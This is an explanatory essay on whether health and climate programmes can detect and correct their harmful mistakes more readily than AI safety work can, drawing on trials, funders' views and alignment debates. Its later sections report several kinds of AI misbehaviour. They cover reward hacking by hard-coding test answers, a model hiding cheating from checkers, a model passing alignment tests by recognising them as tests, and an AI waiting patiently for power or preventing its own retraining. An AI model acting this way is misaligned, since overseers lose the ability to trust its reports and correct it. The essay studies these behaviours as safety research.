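# Whether health and climate work can correct its harmful mistakes in a way AI safety work cannot

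## What it takes to correct an intervention that does harm

Global health programmes, climate policy and AI safety work (efforts to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm) can all worsen the outcomes they are meant to improve. Some people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, argue that health and climate workers can find and fix such mistakes while people in AI safety mostly cannot. The movement favours important, neglected problems, where mistakes can do more harm. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains that setting back work on an important problem does more harm than setting back work on a minor one, and that each person has more influence on the direction of a neglected field.

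### Harm, side effects and no effect

An intervention backfires when it worsens the outcome its designers wanted to improve, or when it does more harm than good overall. Wasting money on a programme that changes nothing does not count as backfiring.

Public health researchers divide the harms further. Bavli (2023), in *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, uses Bonell and colleagues' distinction between "paradoxical effects" and "harmful externalities". A paradoxical effect worsens the outcome the programme was meant to improve. One programme for 13- to 15-year-olds in England aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school, but evaluators found more pregnancies among the girls who took part than in the control group, and more missed school days. A harmful externality is harm to some other outcome. Opioids, for example, relieve pain, but some patients become addicted to them.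 Deciding whether such a side effect amounts to backfire requires weighing the harm against the benefit.

A single study can reveal more than one unwanted result. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* describes a British trial of a school improvement programme, Achievement for All, in which attendance did not improve and pupils made less progress in reading.

"No effect" is the hardest of these findings to interpret, because it can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to tell. Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a 2018 review from an organisation that pools medical evidence, contains both a clear result and an unclear one. Treated nets cut child deaths by 17% compared with no nets, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 11% to 23%. Compared with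 untreated nets, the best estimate is a larger cut of about a third, but it is based on far fewer children, and the interval runs from 64% fewer deaths to 23% more. The trials behind that estimate cannot by themselves rule out harm, but they are not evidence of harm either, and the reviewers still judge that treated nets probably work better than untreated ones.

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether the total effect of an action is positive or negative. It is broader than the uncertainty expressed by a confidence interval, which covers one outcome, in the people a study followed, for as long as the study lasted. The total effect also includes other outcomes, other people and later effects. So researchers can be sure that a programme improved the outcome it aimed at and still be unsure whether its total effect was positive.

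Bavli defines a "public health error" as any decision by health officials that leads to substantially worse results for health than an available alternative. A programme that saves fifty lives when the same money could have saved five hundred is an error by that standard, but it has not backfired.

### Observing the outcome

Correcting a harmful intervention takes four steps. Someone has to observe the outcome. Someone has to attribute it to the intervention by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. Someone with authority has to change course, and someone has to repair the damage. An intervention's correctability is how far people can get through these steps, so it is a matter of degree. Economists have formal models of the benefit of keeping a decision reversible. Feedback is evidence about an action's results that arrives while people can still change the action. Whether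 evidence arrives in time depends largely on the detection lag, which is the time between the start of a harm and its recognition as an effect of the intervention.

A hypothetical district has 100 villages and 20,000 children under five. Its health office gives every household insecticide-treated bed nets and, to pay for them, stops spraying house walls with insecticide. The officials do not know that the local mosquitoes survive the insecticide on the nets.

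Now suppose that another hypothetical foundation grants $2 million to a campaign for a law requiring outside testers to examine powerful AI systems before release. A weak version of the law passes, but the campaign also makes testing a partisan issue, which defeats a much stricter bill that would otherwise have passed two years later. If the country ends up less safe than it would have been without the grant, this project has backfired too.

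Observing the harm in the district requires little more than a register of deaths. Cochrane gives a rate of 37.8 deaths a year per 1,000 young children without treated nets, or about 750 deaths in the district, and its 2018 review estimates that nets save 5.6 lives per 1,000. Officials would therefore hope for somewhat over 100 fewer deaths. Suppose that 910 children die instead. Somebody would see that total within the year if the district kept a good register, but without one nobody would add up the deaths.

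Harm can also go unnoticed when the records are good but nobody looks for it. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of an alcohol programme, states that few public health evaluations look explicitly for unintended harms. The trial's designers wrote out in advance how their own project might do damage. Some harms are also too rare for any trial to detect. Bavli cites work by Carpenter and Ting on American drug regulation, which acknowledges that certain side effects appear only after a drug has reached a much larger population.

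The foundation has a worse problem, because no register records what it cares about, which is the chance of serious harm from AI over the coming decades. It has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that outcome. Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for large donors, suggests several in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*. One is whether a bill borrows language from a group's publications. Another is how influential congressional staff say the group has been, which they will often tell a caller. Lewars thinks funders neglect even these measures. He describes a project whose team reported its success as 20 policy recommendations and conceded, when pressed, that only 20% had been even partly implemented.

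Better proxies would help the foundation learn whether the campaign is getting what it asked for. In the invented case, the law passed with the group's wording in it, and every indicator looks good. The nets have proxies too, such as the number delivered or the number hanging over beds. But trials have shown that nets reduce deaths, at least before resistance to the insecticide became widespread (Cochrane's reviewers drew on trials from 1987 to 2001). No comparable evidence shows how clauses in a statute affect the risk from AI. Lewars grants that if reasonable people disagree about whether slowing AI development is good on balance, no monitoring plan will solve that.

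### Attributing it to the intervention

Suppose that the register works and shows the 910 deaths. The switch from spraying to nets may be to blame, but so may a wet season or a measles outbreak. Officials need to know how many children would have died that year if spraying had continued, and nobody can observe that number. J-PAL's *Why Randomize?* explains that evaluators can only infer it from a comparison group. (J-PAL is a research network whose affiliates have run more than 1,100 randomised trials of social programmes.) The easiest comparisons all depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Comparing the district with itself a year earlier assumes that nothing else changed. Comparing families who took nets with families who refused them assumes that the families were alike to begin with, but the more cautious ones may have taken the nets.

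A randomised trial uses a lottery to decide who receives the intervention. Suppose the officials had started with 50 of the 100 villages and chosen them this way. *Findings from a cluster randomised trial of unconditional cash transfers in Niger* describes such a lottery, held for a trial on the timing of cash payments. Researchers put the names of villages into identical envelopes, and participants at a public meeting of village leaders drew them blind. Because the draw does not depend on rainfall, clinics or caution, with enough villages the two halves will be similar on average in all these respects, including the ones nobody thought to measure. A wet season would then raise deaths in both halves, so a difference in deaths between them would point to the nets.

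Chance alone would still produce some gap in deaths between the two halves of the district. Each half has 10,000 children, about 375 of whom would be expected to die in a year. If deaths were independent, the difference between the halves would have a standard deviation of about 27, the square root of 375 + 375. A gap of 20 deaths would therefore mean very little, but luck would produce a gap as large as 80 (say, 455 against 375), which is nearly three standard deviations, only a few times in a thousand. In practice, evaluators allow a wider margin because neighbours share mosquitoes, so their deaths are not independent.

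Trials can draw lots among villages instead of households because an intervention often affects neighbours who never received it. If those neighbours are in the comparison group, the trial can't accurately measure the intervention's effect.

A trial's comparison group may not last, either. *The Effect of India's Total Sanitation Campaign on Defecation Behaviors* reports a trial across 80 villages in which the district administration agreed to bring the programme to all the control villages after the study. That seems fair to the villages, but if the programme caused a harm that took ten years to appear, there would be no untreated villages left for comparison. Researchers can sometimes measure long-term effects anyway. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* describes an American experiment with housing vouchers that families could use only in less poor neighbourhoods. Early on,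 the adults who moved earned no more than before. Twenty years later, tax records showed higher incomes among those who had moved as children, so it would have been premature to conclude early on that the vouchers had no effect on income.

A campaign aimed at a national legislature has no comparison group, because there is only one country, and it either had the campaign or did not. J-PAL gives the example of a central bank's monetary policy, where the sample size is one and no version of the country with a different policy exists for comparison. A national carbon tax or a national health law has the same problem.

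The stricter AI bill failed. Critics of the campaign can blame the quarrel it started, and its supporters can reply that the bill would have failed anyway. The evidence fits both explanations because we can't observe what would have happened without the campaign.

Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, compare two real campaigns that show how little such a record proves. American advocates of health care reform and of a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions both worked for over a decade, with a lot of money and similar strategies. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt suggest the difference may have been mainly luck. They add that advocacy has complications a bednet programme does not face. Several groups usually push for the same law, which makes it hard to tell who deserves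 credit, and opponents study tactics that work and find ways to counter them. An early win may even rouse the opposition and make later change harder, as happened to the invented campaign. They conclude that judging advocacy is a craft rather than a science. This view has critics, and a later article in the same journal treats it as one side of a debate.

A group can test parts of a campaign with a lottery. For example, it could randomly choose which legislators to brief, then compare how the briefed and unbriefed legislators vote. That would show whether briefings change votes, but not whether the votes made anyone safer.

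### Changing course and repairing the damage

When evidence shows that a programme does harm, someone with the authority to stop it still has to act. The district's officials may not act on a sound trial because the minister has already announced the nets. Bavli counts a regulator's failure to respond to evidence of harm as an error in its own right, separate from the approval of a bad product. Officials can also cancel a good programme after one wet year without establishing what caused that year's results.

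Politicians sometimes commission evidence to constrain their successors' decisions. According to J-PAL, Mexico's president Ernesto Zedillo commissioned a randomised trial of the cash transfer programme PROGRESA partly to keep party politics out of the decision about its future. The trial compared 320 communities in the programme with 186 comparison communities. After the government changed in 2000, the new administration kept the programme and expanded it.

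In the AI case, authority is divided among several parties. The foundation can refuse to renew the grant and the group can change its tactics, but neither can repeal the law or end the quarrel.

To repair the harm, the district can resume spraying, which will make next year's children safer, but nothing can be done for the children who died. Even in the easier of the two cases, then, correction mostly stops the harm from growing. Repair can also happen before anyone understands the cause. A shipment of malaria drugs, for example, might reduce deaths while the nets that caused the trouble remain in use.

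Some laws are much easier to undo than others. Teles and Schmitt contrast the deregulation of American airlines, which created forces that kept it in place despite strong opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was gradually undone. If the hypothetical AI law behaves like the tax act, a better one may replace it. But nobody can restore the two or more years without the stricter bill, and that loss could be small or enormous, depending on what AI developers did in the meantime.

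### What AI safety work covers

The policy campaign represents only one part of AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, divides technical research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. Funders define the field more broadly. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, set up its new AI fund to support technical safety, governance, forecasting and "field-building" (bringing people and organisations into the work). Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists gaps that include security software for AI developers and policy advocacy in countries that few groups cover. The same funder's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance adds law, international coordination and strategic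 analysis.

Technical work, in the narrow sense, means methods for making or checking a particular AI system. AI safety strategy means the higher-level choices about which research, policies, companies and campaigns deserve support to reduce the risks from AI. The same project can look quite different as technical work than as strategy.

A researcher with a new way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests can put the same thousand requests to a copy with the training and a copy without it, and compare the answers that afternoon. A health official never has two identical districts to compare. The researcher's result is still a proxy, since a model may behave differently once the public is using it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI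 Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. But if the method fails her test, she knows it and can try another.

Suppose an AI safety researcher's method passes its test. A company adopts it, feels safer, and releases its next model six months earlier than it otherwise would have. Whether her work made the world better off is now a question about strategy, and she can't observe what would have happened if she had never published.

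## The view that health and climate work can correct itself and AI safety cannot

Jeff Kaufman made an early case for this view in *Why Global Poverty?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in August 2015. The talk compares charity with shopping. People who buy themselves something that turns out to be no good can complain or shop elsewhere. When they buy something for a stranger, it may never arrive, and the stranger may not know that anyone sent it. Even recipients who know that something is wrong can rarely make the giver listen.

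All charity has this problem, and Kaufman thinks it matters because people without good feedback "tend to go in random directions". Global poverty charities can get around it by bringing recipients into the decisions, handing out cash so that people choose what they need, or running experiments.

He saw no such remedy for AI risk. Researchers might reason that a safe AI needs certain properties and that proving certain theorems would help. They might prove them, and mathematicians might admire the work. But if they had chosen the wrong mathematics, they would have no way to find out, because "everything will still seem like it's going well."

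Kaufman was describing the AI safety research of 2015, much of which was mathematics about systems that did not exist yet. Researchers can now test many of their methods on working models, and Kaufman revised his view in 2022. The argument now fits strategy better than research, because the invented testing law looked like a success, as a correct but useless theorem can.

Kaufman thought that some work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss) does get feedback. Astronomers understand the danger from asteroids fairly well, but because they do, governments already fund the work. He suspected there might be a cause that was both neglected and measurable, but he had no candidates.

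### Errors that nobody can refute

In late 2020, Vaden Masrani's *A case against strong longtermism* and Ben Chugg's *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* made a more philosophical version of the argument. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Masrani and Chugg attacked a strong form of it from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that we can often ignore the first 100 or even 1,000 years of an action's effects when we first evaluate it.

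Chugg objects to the numbers behind this. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that at least 10^15 people will live in the future, and that $1 billion of well-chosen grants could cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives 10^10 expected lives saved for $1 billion, or 100,000 for a $10,000 donation. If the grants do only a hundredth as much good, the donation still saves 1,000 expected lives. The same donation would save about four lives if spent on bed nets, using Kaufman's rough figure of $2,300 a life from the charity evaluator GiveWell. A critic can cut the AI estimate further, but a defender can then raise the number of future people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has put as high as 10^64.

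Chugg's objection relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people propose claims that could turn out false and discard the ones that fail. If no observation could count against a claim, nobody has to discard it, and any mistake in it persists. Chugg grants that GiveWell's estimates are uncertain too, and that the difference is one of degree. But a new study can contradict those estimates, and GiveWell then has to revise them. If one person thinks AI safety work will cut existential risk by 5% and another thinks 10^-19%, Chugg sees no way to tell who is closer to the truth.

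Masrani goes further in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, citing Popper's 1957 argument that nobody can predict humanity's future. Chugg similarly argues that future problems will depend on how people solve today's, and that nobody has found those solutions yet.

Only part of this applies to a danger that people expect within years. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a later essay by a different critic, cites Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias, who argue that near-term danger justifies work on existential risk whatever one thinks about distant generations. About eight billion people are alive today. If $1 billion cuts the chance that they all die by 0.001 percentage points, it saves 80,000 expected lives, at $12,500 each. Bed nets save a life for $2,300. If the same money cuts the chance by 0.01 percentage points, the cost falls to $1,250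 a life. When only people alive today are counted, then, the claim that AI safety work saves lives more cheaply than bed nets can turn out false, as Popper would want. Whether it is false depends on the size of the cut, which nobody has measured.

Dated forecasts make AI safety work slightly easier to correct. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of expert opinion, with 272 participants. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, and a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would. By 2031 people will be able to check whether such a catastrophe happened.

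They will still know little about whether safety work helped. Suppose the risk is 21.5% if the work makes no difference, and someone thinks the work is equally likely to halve the risk, to about 11%, or double it, to 43%. The chance of reaching 2031 without a catastrophe is 89% in the first case and 57% in the second. By Bayes' rule, reaching 2031 safely should raise this person's confidence that the work helped from 50% to only 61%. A catastrophe would leave them 80% confident that the work had increased the risk, but by then it might be too late to correct much.

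One commenter on Chugg's essay suggested looking at forecasters' track records on other questions. That would help show whose judgement to trust, although forecasters who do well on questions with clear answers may not do well on a question that never gets one.

A person can reject Popper and still distrust work without feedback. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* accepts Bayesian reasoning and treats existential risk as important, but compares donors with amateur investors. Most amateur investors would do better to hold a broad mix of assets than to act on their own market calculations, and donors who rely on calculations that are never checked may be making the same mistake. The analogy is reasonable, but investors' returns are on record, while nobody has comparable figures for donors.

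### What people in the field concede

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and later joined the AI company Anthropic. Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in late July 2025 and released that October. Wiblin asked whether people on well-defined AI projects could be 60% confident of doing good, or only about 51%. Karnofsky answered that the odds were "worse than 51/49". He went on to give the figure as "50+ε%", meaning barely better than even, though his first answer is often repeated and can sound out of context as if he expects harm.

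Karnofsky was also judging the work by its effects over billions of years. He accepted that 60/40 might be reasonable for a smaller scope, and he pointed people who want a small but robustly positive impact towards global poverty or farm animal welfare. He thought that bed nets would also be close to 50/50 if judged by their effects on all future generations. So the remark supports Kaufman's argument less than it seems to, since most of Karnofsky's doubt comes from the length of the future, which makes every cause harder to judge.

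According to Linch, one of its grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially from AI and pandemics. When a reader suggested that donors would like some reassurance that their money would not do net harm, a grantmaker at the fund declined to give it. Speaking personally, this grantmaker doubted that any action aimed at the long-term future could have more than a 70% chance of being net positive, and perhaps not more than 60%. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Elias Schmied (2026) gives a figure of "maybe 60%" for AI safety as a whole so far, though he holds it loosely. These are all personal judgements. Karnofsky and the grantmaker were talking about single projects or actions, while Schmied was talking about the entire field.

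Backing many projects can partly make up for poor odds on each. If a fund makes 100 equally important grants, each with an independent 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing harm, the helpful grants will outnumber the harmful ones about 97% of the time. If each grant has only a 51% chance of helping, that falls to 54%. Karnofsky likewise expected better odds from doubling all the work in the field than from one person's project. But the fund's grantmaker warned that grants are not independent, because people choose them on shared assumptions, and if those are wrong, many grants go wrong together. A single very bad grant could also cancel out all the good ones. Without feedback, a fund could keep making grants on a wrong assumption for years.

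Odds this close to even also make feedback very valuable. A ten-year programme might have a 51% chance of saving 10 lives a year and a 49% chance of causing 10 deaths a year. If nobody can tell which is happening, the expected gain over the ten years is two lives. If the managers can recognise harm after two years and stop, a harmful programme causes 20 deaths instead of 100, and the expected gain rises to about 41 lives.

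### How AI safety work might backfire

Schmied published his list in June 2026 because he knew of no good list of the ways AI safety work in general could do harm. Some entries depend on moral questions that no data could settle, such as whether AI systems might deserve moral concern. Four other entries are easier to trace step by step.

Safety work can speed up AI progress. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and better products attract money and researchers. People have raised this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Schmied adds that safety groups can have the same effect by drawing talent and attention to AI, and he thinks such groups contributed to varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

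*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that faster progress leaves less time for safety research. If developers move twice as fast, they replace each generation of AI systems twice as soon, and safety researchers have half as long to use that generation in their work. Competition also moves people from safety work to making systems more capable. The paper is about companies and countries that race deliberately, but its point about time applies to any speed-up. If a researcher's method contributed to a speed-up, she would mostly notice developers everywhere using it, and she would hope to see the same thing if the method were making AI safer.

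Political polarisation works more slowly. Once a campaign has made AI safety a partisan issue, as the invented one did, politicians in the other party can gain by opposing it. When Wiblin asked whether AI is unusually prone to accidental harm, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that in global health nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but in AI some coalition is always working for the opposite of what you want. That makes it easier to turn people against you. He had also heard many stories of people who badly annoyed somebody while doing great safety work. The campaigners may not notice the damage, because a partisan fight can bring in donations and volunteers.

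Research can also make people feel safer than they are. Karnofsky's example is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It might work fairly well but also persuade people that the problem is closer to being solved than it is, so that they move on to other things. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) draws a comparison with sports equipment, citing Hagel and Meeuwisse's finding that compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey were associated with more aggressive play. It proposes that safety training moves risk from a model's visible answers to behavior that developers rarely measure, such as how groups of AI systems act together or how a model behaves in different languages. The hockey finding is weak evidence about AI developers, but if risk did move in this way, the usual safety scores would improve while it was happening.

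The last of the four is concentration of power. People who fear that AI systems will escape human control usually want fewer AI projects, with strict rules and close control over computing power. But these measures could also help whoever runs the remaining projects to seize power. Spreading AI widely reduces that danger but makes misuse by others more likely. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that most policy work pushes the world one way or the other, so its chance of doing harm approaches 50%. He thought technical researchers face the problem too, because their results influence which policies look workable. Better data would only partly help. A campaigner could know exactly how many AI projects a law had closed and still not know whether that was good, because people disagree about which danger is greater.

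The list of possible harms supplements Kaufman's argument with cases in which people doing harm would see much the same signs as people doing good. It is not evidence that these harms are common, and a pessimist could write such a list for any cause. Researchers have documented only some mistakes in AI safety work.

### Climate change and the argument in premises

Kaufman did not discuss climate change, but his argument easily extends to it. Governments and researchers estimate greenhouse gas emissions every year, by country and industry. Emissions are only a proxy for the damage from warming, but scientists understand the link well enough to be confident that lower emissions mean less warming. If a country taxes carbon and its power stations' emissions go up, officials can see the rise within a year or two, though they still have to work out whether the tax or a cold winter caused it.

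AI safety strategy has no proxy so closely tied to the risk. Even the grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested some green energy projects when considering what work might be reliably positive, and estimated that choosing them would give up at least 99.9% of the expected benefit.

One objection is that climate workers also depend on long-range predictions. Max Daniel replied to Masrani that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind", a remark Masrani quotes at the start of *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. According to *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, most of the existential risk that the philosopher Toby Ord attributes to climate change comes from the chance that the models are wrong, and yearly emissions figures do not show whether they are. But Kaufman's argument needs only a difference in degree, because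 a government that learns after two years that its policy has failed can do far more about it than one that learns after thirty.

The whole argument, in premises, runs as follows:

1. Work in health, climate and AI safety can all backfire, and people often cannot tell beforehand which projects will. (Empirical.)
2. In health and climate work, evidence of harm usually arrives while somebody can still stop the project. (Empirical.)
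3. The people with the power to stop a harmful health or climate project usually do so once they have that evidence. (Empirical.)
4. In AI safety strategy, evidence about whether a project raised or lowered the risk rarely arrives in time, and the proxies can look good either way. (Empirical.)
5. Other things being equal, a chance of harm that people can cut short counts less against a project than the same chance of harm that they cannot. (A principle about how to choose, which no study could establish.)
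6. Therefore the possibility of backfire counts less against health and climate work than against AI safety work, unless the causes also differ in how likely or how large the harms are. (This follows from the other five.)

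## The view that AI safety has feedback, or must do without it

Defenders of AI safety work answer this argument in two ways, often both at once. One is to say that the fourth premise is out of date, because researchers can now run experiments to see whether their methods work. The other is to accept that nobody can get useful feedback on the event that matters most, a catastrophe caused by AI, and to say that careful thought beforehand has to take its place. Both answers could be true, because researchers can learn from experiments on today's systems without observing a catastrophe. But the more someone relies on the claim that there would be no second chance after a catastrophe, the less good experimental results can reassure them.

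### Kaufman's reassessment

In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), Kaufman explained that the complaint about feedback in his talk had mainly been a criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was then working on the mathematics of safe AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out about a year after the talk and greatly influenced the field. Kaufman later interviewed one of its authors and liked the emphasis on grounding research in experiments.

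He also called "mostly wrong" the part of the talk where he could not name a cause that was both neglected and measurable. By 2022 he thought that this ignorance had been a good reason to go looking, and that other people had looked and found useful things to do. He had also lost confidence that governments deal with even the well-understood risks, partly because of how they responded to the pandemic.

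This retreat is smaller than it may sound. His main examples of newly identified projects came from biosecurity, where people can, for instance, test a system for detecting outbreaks on ordinary diseases. He gave no example of an AI policy or campaign whose effect on the risk anyone could check. He also did not tell donors to move their money out of global poverty, because he thought the best projects on existential risk were short of people rather than funds. But he thought someone choosing a career would probably do more good in existential risk, if the work suited them.

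### How a technical project finds out whether it worked

Karnofsky made a much stronger claim in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He recalled that around 2016 his foundation was funding AI safety work with no idea how it was going, and that telling someone they had done a good job was just expressing an opinion. Now, he said, many projects have a definite goal, and "if it works, you'll know it worked." He used to expect little from alignment research and now wants to "shovel" people and money into it. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can check how these experiments work.

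One of his examples is reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a good score without doing the task. If asked to write an app, it might type in the answers the tests check for, so the app passes but can't calculate anything.

To study a fault like this, researchers start with a model that has it, either because ordinary training produced it or because they trained it in on purpose. They call the second kind a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They measure how often the fault appears, apply a remedy to one copy of the model, and compare it with an untreated copy. In the remedy Karnofsky described, developers tell the model during training that hacking is fine and that only the score matters, then tell it the opposite when they put it to real use. They hope that a model that cheats with permission will not learn to cheat against instructions, and Karnofsky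 said that this apparently works to some extent.

Planting a fault in a model also helps researchers check their tests. If a test for hidden goals finds nothing in an ordinary model, either the model has no hidden goal or the test missed it. If the researchers put a goal there themselves, they know the test failed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes an experiment in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who did not know what it was, tried to find it.

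The measurements can still mislead. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of its coding tasks and an automatic checker catches 90% of those cases, so researchers record a rate of 36%. They then apply a remedy, and the recorded rate falls to 9%. The model may now cheat on only 10% of tasks, with the checker still catching 90% of cases. But the recorded rate would also be 9% if the model still cheated on 40% of tasks and had learned to hide it well enough that the checker caught only 22.5% of cases.

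Karnofsky raised this problem himself. He thinks present models are unreliable and limited enough for researchers to put some bounds on how much cheating goes undetected. An obvious extra check for reward hacking is to run the app on inputs the model has never seen. It is much harder to think of such a check for an AI system that wants power and is patient. Karnofsky suggested that such a system's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Its developers would then have no bad behaviour to measure, before or after any remedy.

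### Tests that stand in for the real goal

Nanda and his colleagues work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and their essay describes how a research team can go wrong for months without noticing. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that redescribe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list, in the hope that people can understand what each item means. The team judged its progress by how accurately it could reconstruct the original activity from a given number of items. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to go, or what anyone could do with a somewhat more accurate tool. Kaufman had much the same worry about theorems.

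The team learned more when it tried the tools on tasks with a clear result. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built with a sparse autoencoder would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor when researchers used the tools to make models forget things. The team scaled the research back but did not dismiss the technique, because the tools were good at finding features of a model that nobody had thought to look for.

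The team now recommends that most projects include a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks progress towards the real goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would make you believe that you were closer to the goal. Researchers can still begin by following their curiosity, but the team suggests setting a time limit (its own is two weeks) and then looking for a task that would confirm what they have found.

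So feedback can inform at least some choices about strategy. A team at a large company found that a line of research it had backed was less useful than it had hoped, and moved its effort elsewhere. But the team had not discovered that the research did harm. If interpretability research were making AI companies overconfident, a classifier's score on unfamiliar data would not show it.

Google DeepMind's researchers also warn against trying too hard to do well on a proxy. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen benchmark but miss any serious deception. This is a practical danger, since one Anthropic model passed the company's alignment tests largely because it recognised them as tests.

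Another worry is that measurable tasks will crowd out deeper work. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and thought that asking for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nobody in the exchange could measure which approach reduces the risk from AI faster, which is the sort of question a funder has to answer.

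Karnofsky's claim is therefore best read as a claim about projects. He was less impressed by some of the evidence people use to judge campaigns. He told 80,000 Hours that when he sees people excited about news in AI, he sometimes wonders whether they are pleased that the risk is falling or only that others are agreeing with them. In the same interview, he put the odds that a project does good overall at barely better than even, so he evidently did not think that knowing whether a method works is enough to know whether it makes the world better off.

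### No second try

The older answer to Kaufman's problem is that feedback on existential catastrophes was never going to be available. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) points out that people learned to manage epidemics, droughts and car accidents by trial and error. These disasters happened many times, and the survivors changed their habits and institutions. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could do that. Bostrom concludes that people have to anticipate new threats, act before anything has gone wrong, and accept the sacrifices this requires.

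His first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which some people worried might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists could not safely test this, so they relied on calculation, and they were right to think that the atmosphere would not burn. This shows that forethought can work, but the physicists had a narrow question and a well-tested theory to answer it with. Someone deciding whether a testing law will make AI companies more careful over the next twenty years has no such theory.

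Bostrom's paper illustrates how uncertain this kind of forethought is. He roughly ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. Third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down, and fourth was a "badly programmed superintelligence" (an AI system far more capable than any human). Many people who work on existential risk would now put AI first. They may well be right, but they did not change their minds because they had observed any of these catastrophes.

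Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI have made the best-known version of the argument about AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it went wrong. He does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle, and thinks human scientists could manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that science usually finds its simple, sturdy solutions late. For decades, most neural networks used a mathematical function called a sigmoid, until researchers noticed that a simpler one worked better. He expects people to face the first really dangerous AI with similarly early methods, before they have found the simpler ones that work better.

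In *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define the task as getting useful work out of a superintelligence reliably and without catastrophe. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this task with building a space probe. Engineers can't physically repair a probe after launch. They can send it new software through its antenna, but not if the antenna is faulty. Developers can likewise retrain a misbehaving AI system, unless its misbehaviour includes preventing retraining.

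John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described the problem more broadly in 2022. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth argued that if this works for AI, humanity will probably be all right, so researchers should concentrate on the cases in which it fails. One such case is a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. The process can also fail slowly, when testing never reveals a fault because the system conceals it or because nobody knew what to look for. Each round of fixes then removes only the faults people can see, as in the second reading of the 9% figure.

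### Practice on weaker systems

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, published a reply to Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that people will at some point face a first try at which failure is fatal, but thought they could learn useful things before then. Researchers can produce small versions of the same failures in weaker systems, try out remedies and see which ones work, much as they would in any other field. He thought AI developers lack the pressure to solve the problem that other builders face. People whose bridge keeps falling down have to fix the fault, but a company can build a more powerful AI system without having solved alignment. Christiano therefore thought that the lack of a second try makes the problem much harder for institutions and only somewhat harder for scientists.

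He was fairly optimistic that people would observe failures, but much less optimistic that anybody would change course because of them.

The usual answer is that practice only helps if its lessons carry over. A comment on *A Non-Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes a gap between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Gradual progress does not remove this gap, because methods developed from the first kind of failure still have to prevent the second. Critics of the book reply that the gap is decisive only if today's systems are so different from a superintelligence that work on them is irrelevant. One reader answered that the book does claim this, and that "irrelevant" is probably right, though "insufficient" may be clearer.

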